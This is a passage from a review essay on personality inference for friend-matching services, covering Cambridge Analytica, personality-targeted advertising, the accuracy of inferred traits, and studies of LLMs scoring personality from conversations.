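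The meaning of a connection also varies between sites. Following someone on Twitter does not require their agreement, and people follow newspapers and celebrities as well as friends, so a method that predicts follows well has not solved reciprocal recommendation. Facebook friendships are mutual, but many began offline, at school or at work. Predicting them helps people find acquaintances on the site, which is the main purpose of features such as "People You May Know", but it is weaker evidence about whether two strangers would get on.

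Inferring traits from text does little to solve the cold-start problem either. Li and colleagues included only users who had both written posts and made connections, and a newcomer has done neither. Of the systems with reported results, PersoNet comes closest to helping newcomers, as personality matching is meant to, because they can fill in a questionnaire on their first day. A randomised experiment like the one Finkel and colleagues proposed for eHarmony could show whether newcomers make more lasting friends from personality-based suggestions than from ones based on age, location and interests.

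### Use by platforms and effects on people's networks

Facebook has at least considered inferring personality. A patent it applied for in 2012 and received in 2014 describes estimating users' traits from the words in their messages and other data, then using the results for purposes such as targeting and ranking. But companies patent many things they never use, and Neehal and Mottalib do not list personality among the factors Facebook uses to suggest friends. A large platform might have little reason to use it, since Li and colleagues' results suggest that the connections it already records are much more informative than a few statistics about word use. The apps that do advertise personality matching, such as Timeleft, introduce strangers and so have far fewer existing connections to use.

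Suggestions based on similarity may also narrow people's networks. Li and colleagues note that methods based on mutual friends tend to recommend people close to the user in the friendship graph, which can worsen echo chambers, where people mostly hear from others like themselves. If Anna's friends all went to the same university, their friends probably did too, and each suggestion she accepts gives her more mutual friends with others in that group.

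Personality matching could counteract this kind of narrowing. Friends' personalities are only weakly related, so people with scores like a user's are scattered across the whole network, including groups the user would never meet through friends. But matching would also make the user's friends more alike in personality. Suppose Anna is more open to experience than 90% of people. If friends' scores correlate 0.10, roughly what Yang's team found for openness, her friends' average score will be at about the 55th percentile. If half of her friends then came from a service that suggested only people with the same score as hers, the average would rise to about the 76th.

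Inferred scores could bring back some of the first kind of narrowing, because people who share a language, an age group or a taste in music may get similar scores whatever their personalities. A service that matched on those scores would then unintentionally pair people from similar backgrounds. Designers can check for this by testing whether suggested pairs are more alike in age, location and interests than random pairs, and can limit it by reserving some suggestions for people who differ from the user.

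## Cambridge Analytica and messages fitted to personality

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in the British SCL group, with Alexander Nix as its chief executive. In 2014 and 2015 it obtained personality scores for about 30 million Americans, most of whom had never taken its personality test.

The best evidence about Cambridge Analytica comes from two regulators. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, seized the company's computers and interviewed former staff. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, ruled against the company in December 2019. The company had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC accepted the facts in the complaint as undisputed and ruled without a trial.

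### How one quiz reached tens of millions of people

The company became interested in the Cambridge research on predicting personality from Likes in late 2013 or early 2014. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), the company first discussed working with David Stillwell, whose app myPersonality had gathered a large dataset for academic purposes. Stillwell refused, citing data protection. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the same university, offered to do the work instead.

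Kogan already had a Facebook app, and its age made it valuable. Facebook had long let apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. In April 2014 it announced an end to this, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan turned the old app into a quiz, "thisisyourdigitallife". Commissioner Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, describes how it worked:

1. In the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans, who received a few dollars for answering questions and giving the app access to their Facebook data.
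2. The app collected their Likes, birth dates, cities and lists of friends. It also collected the names, birth dates, cities and Likes of those friends, who had never used the app.
3. Kogan trained an algorithm on the quiz-takers, for whom there were both answers and Likes. The algorithm then scored the friends from their Likes alone.
4. Kogan's company matched the scores to voter records and sent them to Cambridge Analytica's parent group.

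The scores covered the Big Five, political views and how often people voted. Kogan generally required at least 10 Likes before trusting a score. In the study by Youyou and colleagues, software needed 70 Likes to be more accurate than a friend, so scores based on close to 10 Likes were probably inaccurate.

About half of the survey participants at first refused to let the app collect their data. Kogan and the company then promised participants, "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook ID, a number that can be used to find their profile. The FTC ruled that the promise was deceptive.

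Phillips estimates that 250,000 to 270,000 Americans took the quiz and that they had 50 to 65 million friends. Worldwide, the ICO counted up to about 320,000 quiz-takers, and Facebook estimated that the app had reached about 87 million people. On the worldwide figures, each person who took the quiz exposed the data of about 270 others.

### What the company did and what it boasted

The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had broken data protection law, because people had not known about or agreed to the political use of their data. It would have imposed a substantial fine if the company had not collapsed in May 2018. It fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to be open with users and to keep their data secure. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*, Facebook agreed in October 2019 to pay without admitting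 liability. In a related case, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for misleading users about their control over their information.

The company's claims about its abilities are much less certain. Its marketing material advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", but the ICO (2020) said in a final letter to Parliament that this may have been an exaggeration. The largest dataset the ICO listed came from a commercial supplier and had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. The personality data had 10 data points on each of 30 million people. The Facebook data had 570 data points about Likes per person, but many of these may only have recorded that someone had not liked a particular page.

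The company's methods were also ordinary and mostly relied on free, widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about their leaders' public statements.

The ICO suspected that some campaigns, including the 2016 US presidential campaign, used data from the quiz, but it could not tell whether any specific part of a campaign had done so. It therefore could not show that the scores changed anyone's vote. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) states that Cambridge Analytica was involved in Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit. The ICO found that the company took no part in the referendum beyond some early enquiries, and that Kogan's data could not have been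 used there because it covered American voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with the SCL group, placed Vote Leave's Facebook adverts, which may explain the confusion.

Facebook demanded in December 2015 that everyone involved delete the data, and Nix certified in April 2017 that the deletion was complete. The ICO later found that staff had made real efforts to delete the data but were unsure whether they had succeeded. It also found data in personal email accounts. A trained model can keep producing scores after the Likes are deleted, so the FTC's settlements with Kogan and Nix required them to destroy the algorithms as well as the data.

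### Three advertising campaigns

None of this settles whether knowing someone's personality helps to influence them. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in three Facebook campaigns for consumer products, which reached more than 3.7 million people.

Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used Likes. They used the myPersonality data to find which pages were most popular with people at either end of a trait. For example, they treated people who had liked "Stargate" or "Computers" as introverts and those who had liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts. They targeted each person based on a single Like.

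The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. The researchers wrote some adverts for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. The second campaign advertised a crossword app in the same way, with adverts written for people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people and led to 1,130 clicks and 500 installs.

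| Product and audience | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people, matching advert | The same, other advert |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a beauty advert matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, although both groups clicked 0.33% of the time. For the crossword app, matching made people 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install.

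The effect is large in relative terms, but matching brought the retailer only about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching can still be profitable because online adverts are cheap. The retailer spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matching adverts, and between £10 and £16 with the others.

These comparisons also overstate the benefit of matching, because they set a matching advert against one written for the opposite personality. An advertiser without personality data would pick the best single advert and show it to everyone. Suppose the beauty retailer's audience is half introverts and half extraverts. By the rates in the table, matching would bring 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, while showing everyone the introverts' advert would bring 13.6. The gain falls from 54% to 11%. All of that gain comes from the extraverts, among whom a difference this large between the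 two adverts would arise by chance about one time in ten. For the crossword app, the advert for people low in openness did better with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked slightly better than matching.

The third campaign did compare a tailored advert with an ordinary one. The campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The company's usual advert promised "intense action", while the tailored one suggested winding down after a hard day. The tailored advert raised the click rate from 0.56% to 0.73% and the install rate from 0.32% to 0.37%. It may simply have been more appealing to people of any personality, but Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that this was not the only reason for its success.

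### Who saw which advert

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the adverts at random. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people.

Suppose regular buyers of cosmetics make 30 purchases per 100,000 people and everyone else makes 6, whichever advert they see. If regular buyers are 40% of the people who see one advert and 15% of those who see another, the first audience will make 15.6 purchases per 100,000 people and the second 9.6. That difference is bigger than the one measured in the beauty campaign, although the adverts in this example work equally well.

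Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. In their favour, the effects in the first two campaigns remained after they adjusted for age, and for gender where both men and women saw the adverts. Each beauty advert also did best with the audience it was written for. If Facebook had found keener buyers for one advert, that advert should have done better with both audiences.

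The objection still applies, because Facebook knows far more about its users than their age and gender, and it could have selected people differently for each combination of advert and audience. Facebook offers advertisers tests that randomly decide who is eligible to see a campaign. The 2017 results came without random assignment, so they are suggestive but can't establish how much of the difference came from personality.

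### Messages written by language models

In 2017 people had to write each version of an advert, but a language model can now write one for every trait, or every person, at little cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) had participants rate AI-written iPhone adverts aimed at different personalities. More extraverted people found the advert for extraverts more effective, and an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion was associated with being willing to pay $33 more for the phone. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.) For openness the figure was $19, but that result could have been due to chance. These amounts are survey answers, and people may pay less when spending their own money.

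The 2024 study of political microtargeting found a similar effect for adverts that matched people's openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) then tested whether a warning would protect people. A language model classified adverts as appealing to people high or low in openness, and participants saw adverts that either matched or did not match their questionnaire scores. Matching adverts were still more persuasive when participants received a warning. This casts doubt on labels as a safeguard, though the comparison was again with adverts that did not match.

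Studies that compared tailored messages with a good general message have found much smaller effects from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but tailored messages were, on average, no more persuasive than untailored ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it than on personalisation.

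Both studies tailored messages mainly to facts such as age and politics, so they don't rule out a benefit from Big Five scores. But their results are consistent with the crossword campaign, where a message that didn't suit the recipient did badly, while one good message worked about as well as two tailored ones.

### Why this matters for friend matching

A matching service has better data for persuasion than Cambridge Analytica had, because its users answer questions about themselves directly and have a reason to answer carefully if they want good company. Timeleft, for instance, asks users how much family and spirituality matter to them, and a political campaign or a charity could use the answers. The experiments on AI-written messages and warnings are also more relevant to a matching service than to a company that infers personality from Likes, since at least the warning study used questionnaire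 scores.

A company whose scores predict friendship poorly could still sell them to advertisers, who can profit from a small average gain. Some uses could be harmful. Matz and colleagues give the example of casino adverts aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. A friendship app's data may also reveal which of its users are lonely.

Good intentions when data is collected do little to prevent its later misuse. Researchers collected the myPersonality data legitimately, and Cambridge Analytica did not get it because Stillwell refused to share it. A company might agree to share such data after a change of owner or business model. A matching service can reduce this risk by deleting individual answers once it no longer needs them for matching, along with any scores calculated from them.

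A service that chooses whom people meet can also influence them without sending any messages. It might, for example, seat an undecided voter at dinner with five supporters of the same party. The voter would see no advert and have no reason to suspect that anyone had arranged the conversation. One dinner might change nothing, but years of introductions could affect whose opinions a person hears. OkCupid's false match percentages had already shown that displaying a different number can change whom people write to.

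This kind of influence could also be accidental. People low in openness tend to be more conservative, so a service that matched people on openness might seat people who vote the same way at the same table, even if it never asked about politics.

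## How accurate an inferred score is for one person

A matching service uses personality scores to decide which individuals to introduce, so it needs much greater accuracy than an advertiser does. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, cite a common standard for psychological tests, under which a reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. Even the 44-item BFI, with its retest correlation of 0.80, would meet this standard only for comparing groups.

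### What the pooled studies found

Several meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have measured how closely inferred traits agree with self-report questionnaires. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion across social media sites. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) pooled 23 Facebook studies and found an average correlation of 0.34, which would put two people in the right order on a trait 61% of the time. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) pooled 21 studies and found weaker correlations for phone records.

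| Trait | Facebook data | Smartphone data |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A later meta-analysis, *Digital data and personality* (2024), combined 534 results from 42 studies of many kinds of data and found an overall correlation of 0.30. It also pooled studies in which people judged someone's personality, and their ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. On average, the human judges did better than the software, the reverse of what Youyou and colleagues found in 2015. However, the two sets of studies covered different people, so the comparison is indirect.

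### Reasons to doubt the averages

Seventeen of the 23 Facebook studies used data from myPersonality, so they mostly analyse the same population again and are not independent confirmations.

Six of the 23 studies also tested their software on the same people whose data they had used to build it. Markovikj and colleagues, for instance, reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 from only 250 users. Such studies weaken one of the meta-analysis's main conclusions, that correlations were 0.24 higher when the software also had demographic information such as age and sex. Only five studies included this information. The two with the highest correlations did not test their software on separate data, and another had only 167 participants. Farnadi and colleagues, who had the largest sample of the five (3,731 people), found correlations of 0.16 to 0.27.

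The smartphone averages have a different problem. For 17 of the 21 studies, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest correlation each one reported between a single phone habit and the trait. Only the other four supplied a correlation from a model that combined many habits. If a study records 50 unrelated habits of 100 people, the strongest of the 50 correlations will typically be about 0.25 by chance alone, as high as the averages for four of the five traits. With 387 people, the average sample size, it would be about 0.13, so chance does not fully explain the averages. The correlations from the four models were also generally higher. But small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that some disappointing results went unpublished.

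Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, applied a stricter filter to 220 papers. Only a fifth clearly used separate data for training a model, choosing between versions of it and running the final test. Without that separation, researchers who try 50 versions and report the best one will overstate its accuracy. Among the papers that passed and gave usable figures, the highest credible correlations were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. Novikov and colleagues point out that one paper reported perfect classification on three of the Big Five traits, which even a questionnaire can't achieve when the same people take it twice.

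Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.72, like the TIPI, a correlation of 0.34 with its scores implies a correlation of about 0.40 with the trait itself. Even then, an inferred score is very imprecise for one person. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for someone whose inferred score is exactly average is from the 4th to the 96th percentile. With no information, the range would be from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. For someone with an average TIPI score, it is from about the 15th to the 85th.

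### What the scores measure

A correlation with a questionnaire doesn't show what the software has detected. *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) and *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2020) treat inferred scores as psychologists would treat any new test.

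Bleidorn and Hopwood compare software that infers personality from digital footprints to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire from 1943. Its designers kept whichever questions distinguished people with a diagnosis from people without one, whether or not the questions made sense. The test predicted well, but many questions counted towards several scales, and researchers began to call the scales by number because the names did not describe them well. The software selects its evidence in much the same way. Among 167 Facebook users, Golbeck, Robles and Turner found that more neurotic people tended to have longer surnames (r = 0.18), which is probably a coincidence.

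The software is also trained to match questionnaire scores, so it learns to reproduce people's mistakes about themselves. Another criticism is that inferred traits overlap too much. In Park and colleagues' study of status updates, the inferred scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness were each more closely related to the inferred score for another trait than to the questionnaire score for the same trait. One cause is that the software uses the same evidence for several traits. In the myPersonality data, liking Hello Kitty went with high openness and with low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so this one Like can shift a fan's estimates on four traits. Novikov and colleagues describe a study of software developers in which two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five inferred traits.

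Some of the accuracy may come from age and sex. Suppose women score half a standard deviation higher than men on neuroticism, and a program gives every woman the same high score and every man the same low one. Its scores would correlate 0.24 with neuroticism from sex alone. If the program also used other clues and reached 0.33, the Facebook average, its correlation among women alone would be only 0.23. The lower figure is the relevant one for a matching service, which usually already has its users' ages and sexes. Researchers could measure the problem by reporting accuracy separately for men, women and each age group.

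### Other platforms, groups and years

Researchers usually test a model on people from the same sample as its training data, which shows little about how accurate it would be on another site or ten years later. In 2019 Bleidorn and Hopwood knew of no study that had properly tested a model across different populations and kinds of record. They list historical events and new technology among the things that could make a model fail on later users, but don't estimate how much accuracy it would lose.

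Novikov and colleagues found a few studies that tested models across different kinds of text. An and Levitan trained models on either Facebook posts or transcribed speech. When they tested each model on the other dataset instead of its own, accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one direction and from 61% to 53% in the other. Akrami and colleagues trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality, and tested it on texts by people who had completed questionnaires. The model did worse than guessing the average score for everyone, though both the type of text and the source of the scores had changed.

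Accuracy can also vary between groups on the same platform. Gladstone and colleagues predicted personality from spending records. They found that personality was hard to predict for people in highly deprived areas, while age and salary made no difference to accuracy.

Commercial products can be inconsistent even about the same person. Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two services that infer job applicants' personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, using documents from 94 graduate students. Crystal scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Across these traits, its scores from students' résumés had correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 with its scores from their LinkedIn profiles. Its scores could also change with the résumé's file format. Two students scored about 30 on steadiness when their résumés were plain text and about 60 when they were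 PDFs, and two others' scores differed by as much in the opposite direction.

Humantic AI's dominance scores from the original résumés correlated at 0.09 with its scores from versions without names and links, though the researchers ran the two versions four months apart. Such low agreement limits how accurate the scores can be. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, the correlation between the scores is the product of their correlations with the trait. Two equally accurate scores that correlate at 0.09 would therefore each correlate at 0.3 with the trait, or less if they shared some errors.

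### What modest accuracy is good for

Marengo and Montag conclude that scores inferred from Facebook are not accurate enough to assess individuals but can be useful for groups. Group averages are more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out. If inferred scores correlate 0.4 with a trait, the margin of error is about 1.8 standard deviations either way for one person and about 0.09 for the average of 400 people. This assumes that the errors are unrelated. If everyone in a town uses a slang word that the software associates with extraversion, including more residents will not correct the average.

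Weak scores can also help when selecting many people, if some mistakes are acceptable. At the same accuracy, about 77% of users in the top tenth for inferred extraversion would be more extraverted than average. That could be useful to a company selling party supplies, even though it would be wrong about nearly a quarter of its audience.

Another defence is that behaviour captures things self-reports miss. In Youyou and colleagues' study, software predicted some facts about people's lives better than their own questionnaires did. Bleidorn and Hopwood note that software judgements of the same person also agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.62) than different friends' judgements did (0.38). They suggest asking what each method measures instead of which is better. On this view, some of the disagreement between an inferred score and a questionnaire isn't error. That is plausible,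 but a matching service would then have to show that matching people on whatever the software measures helps them get on.

### How errors affect matching

Matching makes the errors worse because it depends on two people's scores. Suppose true and inferred scores are jointly normal, users are independent of one another, the five traits are uncorrelated, and the correlation between true and inferred scores is the same for every trait, r. For one trait, let d be the true difference between two people and e the difference between their inferred scores, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between d and e is then also r.

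The distance formula for comparing profiles adds up squared differences. For normal variables, the covariance of d² and e² is 2r² and each has a variance of 2, so

correlation between d² and e² = 2r² / 2 = r²

Adding up five traits multiplies the covariance and both variances by five, so the correlation stays at r². If a service's inferred trait scores correlate at 0.4 with the true scores, its estimate of the squared distance between two people correlates at only 0.16 with the true squared distance. If the trait scores correlate at 0.3, that figure falls to 0.09. Adding more traits inferred with the same accuracy would not raise the correlation.

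The last column of this table shows how often two people with identical inferred scores, the best case, would really be more alike than two people chosen at random.

| Correlation of each score with the trait | Correlation of inferred with true squared distance | Identical scores: more alike than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 0.85 (a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.72) | 0.72 | 91% |

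These figures illustrate the effect under the assumptions above and do not describe any actual service. Inferred traits can overlap, for example, so one misleading Like could make two people seem alike on several traits at once. Accuracy also differs between traits. Agreeableness, which mattered in the Dutch friendship study, had the lowest average accuracy from Facebook data, at 0.28, which would fall to 0.08 for squared distance.

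The errors also reduce any benefit from matching similar people. Suppose similarity, measured by the squared distance between two people's true traits, correlates 0.10 with how much they like each other. If the inferred traits correlate 0.4 with the true ones, and are related to liking only through them, inferred similarity would correlate 0.016 with liking. A service would need about 800 introductions for an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, and about 30,000 for the second.

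Matching on inferred scores could work better than this if people with similar Likes also share interests, since strangers in Launay and Dunbar's experiment liked each other more when they had more in common. But a service could match people on shared interests by comparing their Likes directly, without inferring personality.

### Who bears the errors

An advertiser that misjudges someone loses the price of an advert, whereas a mistake in friend matching mostly harms the user. Two people who are badly matched at least find out when they meet, but they can't complain about a good introduction that the service failed to make, because they don't know they missed it.

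Suppose a service infers agreeableness with a correlation of 0.28 and stops recommending the fifth of its users who score lowest. About two thirds of the people it excluded would not belong in the lowest fifth, and about a third would be more agreeable than average. They would notice only that they had few matches, and the service would not discover its mistake if it collected ratings only from people who had met.

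eHarmony's rejected applicants had at least filled in a questionnaire. People whom software scores from their digital footprints may not know that a score exists. Rhea and colleagues write that job seekers typically receive no notice of algorithmic screening, and they found that Humantic AI's opt-out form appeared not to work. The service kept old scores and produced new ones for people whose details the researchers had entered. It also stored links between email addresses and LinkedIn profiles, and in one case it linked a student's profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. A later document containing that address could then have received a score based on the wrong person.

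A matching service can avoid much of this by giving its users a personality questionnaire. Dhelim and colleagues judge questionnaires to be generally more accurate than inference, and the TIPI takes about a minute to complete. People who fill in a questionnaire also know that the service is measuring their personality, and they know what they have told it.

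## Reading personality from conversations with AI, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, software that inferred personality usually had to be trained on data from people with known questionnaire scores, as Park and colleagues' Facebook model was. A general language model such as GPT-4 can score a person on five traits from a sample of their writing without this training. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the request includes no scored examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes the change as a move from hand-built word lists such as LIWC to raw text.

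The text available for inferring personality has also changed, because people now talk to chatbots about their work, health and quarrels. The company that runs the chatbot can keep a record of everything they write.

### How a prompt produces a trait score

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) published the prompt they used with GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. They told the model to rate the user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, based on how the user responded to questions and what they shared about themselves. They then gave it the transcript of a conversation and a reminder to give only whole numbers and not to respond to anything in the conversation. They ran the prompt three times for each person and averaged the scores.

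This works because a language model learns to predict how text continues by training on a vast amount of writing by and about people. If a transcript mentions three parties in a week, a 5 for extraversion is a more likely continuation than a 2, even though nobody set a weight for the word "party".

Other researchers have worded their prompts differently. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* asked for scores between -0.5 and +0.5 and, in some versions, a confidence rating from 0 to 1. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* told GPT-4o that it was an expert psychologist and listed the facets of each trait, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness. A confidence rating would help a matching service ignore doubtful scores only if the scores rated as more confident were also more accurate.

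Fine-tuning a classifier is closer to the older methods. Researchers train a language model, often a small one, on texts by people whose personality scores they know. The model outputs a probability for each class, such as low, medium or high extraversion, and training adjusts its weights until the correct class tends to get the highest probability. Adding a new trait requires more training, whereas zero-shot prompting only requires a new prompt.

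But a zero-shot model isn't fitted to people's questionnaire answers, so its scores can be too high or too low for everyone. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 rated people lower than they rated themselves on all five traits. The average gap was about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 for neuroticism, on a five-point scale. A constant shift doesn't affect the correlations, but it would affect a service that scored some users by questionnaire and others by chatbot. Suppose two people have identical questionnaire scores, and the service replaces one person's scores with GPT-4's, which are lower by the average gap on each trait. The distance formula would then give the pair a similarity of 0.29, lower than the 0.37 for A and C in the earlier example, who differed on three traits.

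The direction of the error can also vary. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, from November 2026, describes a study in which ten people and six chatbots, including Gemma and Gemini, rated self-descriptions by 70 people. The chatbots tended to give the writers higher scores for openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. A service that switched to a new model could therefore suddenly change its users' scores. It could correct for this by rescaling the model's scores to match some users' questionnaire results, but it would then need users with known scores after all.

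### A chatbot that asks questions

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer personality from Facebook status updates. The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, and at between 0.22 and 0.33 for individual traits. Peters and Matz called this similar to the accuracy of models trained for the purpose, which is a little generous because Park's team had reached 0.38. At that higher accuracy, though, only about three more pairs of people per hundred would be ranked in the correct order. On several traits, the scores were more accurate for women and younger people.

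A chatbot can ask people for information that they haven't chosen to share in Facebook posts. In February 2024, Peters and colleagues had 566 Americans exchange messages with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 turns each, then complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of three instructions.

| Chatbot's instruction | Average correlation with self-report | Range across traits | Pairs in the right order |
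|---|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits, without letting them know | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Get to know the user and get a sense of their character | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54% |

The same model did the scoring each time, so the difference came from what people revealed in the conversations. The results were similar whether the researchers told people to chat naturally or to use the chatbot however they liked.

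The participants did not know the purpose of the study, and the first chatbot was instructed to keep the conversation from feeling like an assessment. Peters and colleagues found no systematic drop in how natural or pleasant people rated the conversation. In 10 of 12 comparisons, however, the assessing chatbot's average rating was lower than that of the chatbot that was only getting to know people. The gap was at most half a point on a seven-point scale, which few users would notice.

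An average of 0.44 is better than the 0.35 that Gosling's students achieved after talking to a stranger for 15 minutes. But a chatbot that asks about someone's social life is collecting a kind of self-report. People who describe themselves as more outgoing than they are will probably do so both in the chat and in the questionnaire they fill in minutes later. A person's mood that day will also affect both. A stricter test would compare the chatbot's scores with a questionnaire completed weeks earlier, or with ratings by friends.

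The figures for individual traits are also rough, because each combination of instructions had only about 95 people. For agreeableness, the assessing chatbot's scores correlated 0.47 with self-reports among people told to chat naturally and 0.25 among the rest. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.15.

Accuracy falls further in matching because the service compares two people. By the earlier squared-distance calculation, it would be about 0.20 for the assessing chatbot and 0.01 for the helpful assistant. A service using conversations would therefore match people much more accurately by interviewing them than by analysing their ordinary chats. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* takes the interview approach further.

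In that 2026 study, the chatbot asks one question about a trait and, if the answer is vague, one follow-up about the same story.

### Stable answers that miss the trait

Zhu, Jin and Coifman got much weaker results in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025). They used 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and analysed the 518 people with complete scores on the ten-item BFI-10. They tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

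GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest correlation for a single questionnaire statement, 0.27 for "tends to be lazy", and the highest for a whole trait, 0.25 for conscientiousness. No model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not make them more accurate.

Yet the scores were very stable. When the researchers ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews, agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the five traits, where 1 means identical scores. Agreement was 0.93 for the statement "is outgoing, sociable", but the three main models' scores for that statement were negatively correlated with people's own answers.

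A score can be this reliable without being valid because a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose 6% of the variance in a model's scores comes from people's real traits, 84% from things it consistently mistakes for signs of those traits, such as the subject of the interview, and 10% from chance. Two runs would correlate 0.90 with each other, but each would correlate only 0.24 with the real traits. Averaging many runs would remove the variance due to chance but not the variance due to consistent mistakes.

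Running a model again on the same transcript is also an easier test than giving people the same questionnaire twice. The students who retook the TIPI did so six weeks later, when their mood and circumstances could have changed. To test a language model in the same way, researchers would have to interview the same people again, on different topics, and check whether their scores stayed the same.

A newer model has not solved the problem. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* tested GPT-5 mini on interviews with 518 people, probably the same ones. The model's best correlation with the questionnaire was 0.16, again for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was slightly negative (-0.09).

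### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably in what people were asked. The interviewers followed a script about recent experiences, and the participants came from studies of people coping with events such as illness or stress at work. Someone describing a serious illness may sound anxious whatever their usual temperament, and may have no reason to mention whether they are tidy. Peters and colleagues' most successful chatbot was set up to look for evidence about all five traits. When their chatbot was set up only to get to know people, the average correlation was 0.22, which is much closer to the interview results.

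The length of the questionnaire matters less than the amount of text, at least when there is little text. If the BFI-10 has a reliability of 0.72, like the TIPI, and the 60-item questionnaire has one of 0.90, using the longer one would raise a correlation of 0.25 only to about 0.28. With 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) from each interview, GPT-4o mini's scores had correlations below 0.06 with most traits. With 1,000 tokens, the highest correlation was 0.22.

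Wright, Ringwald and colleagues got better results from more personal material in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. More than 160 people either kept short daily video diaries or recorded whatever was on their minds, and models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama answered personality questions as if they were each person. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind* reports that the models' answers agreed closely with self-ratings and that the models often did better than friends or family. It also says the study did not test friends' or family's judgements, so this comparison must rely on other studies. The models' scores were also related to people's stress, social behaviour and mental health diagnoses, which suggests the scores contained some real information.

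The table shows which model each of the main zero-shot results concerns.

| Study | Model | Text | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
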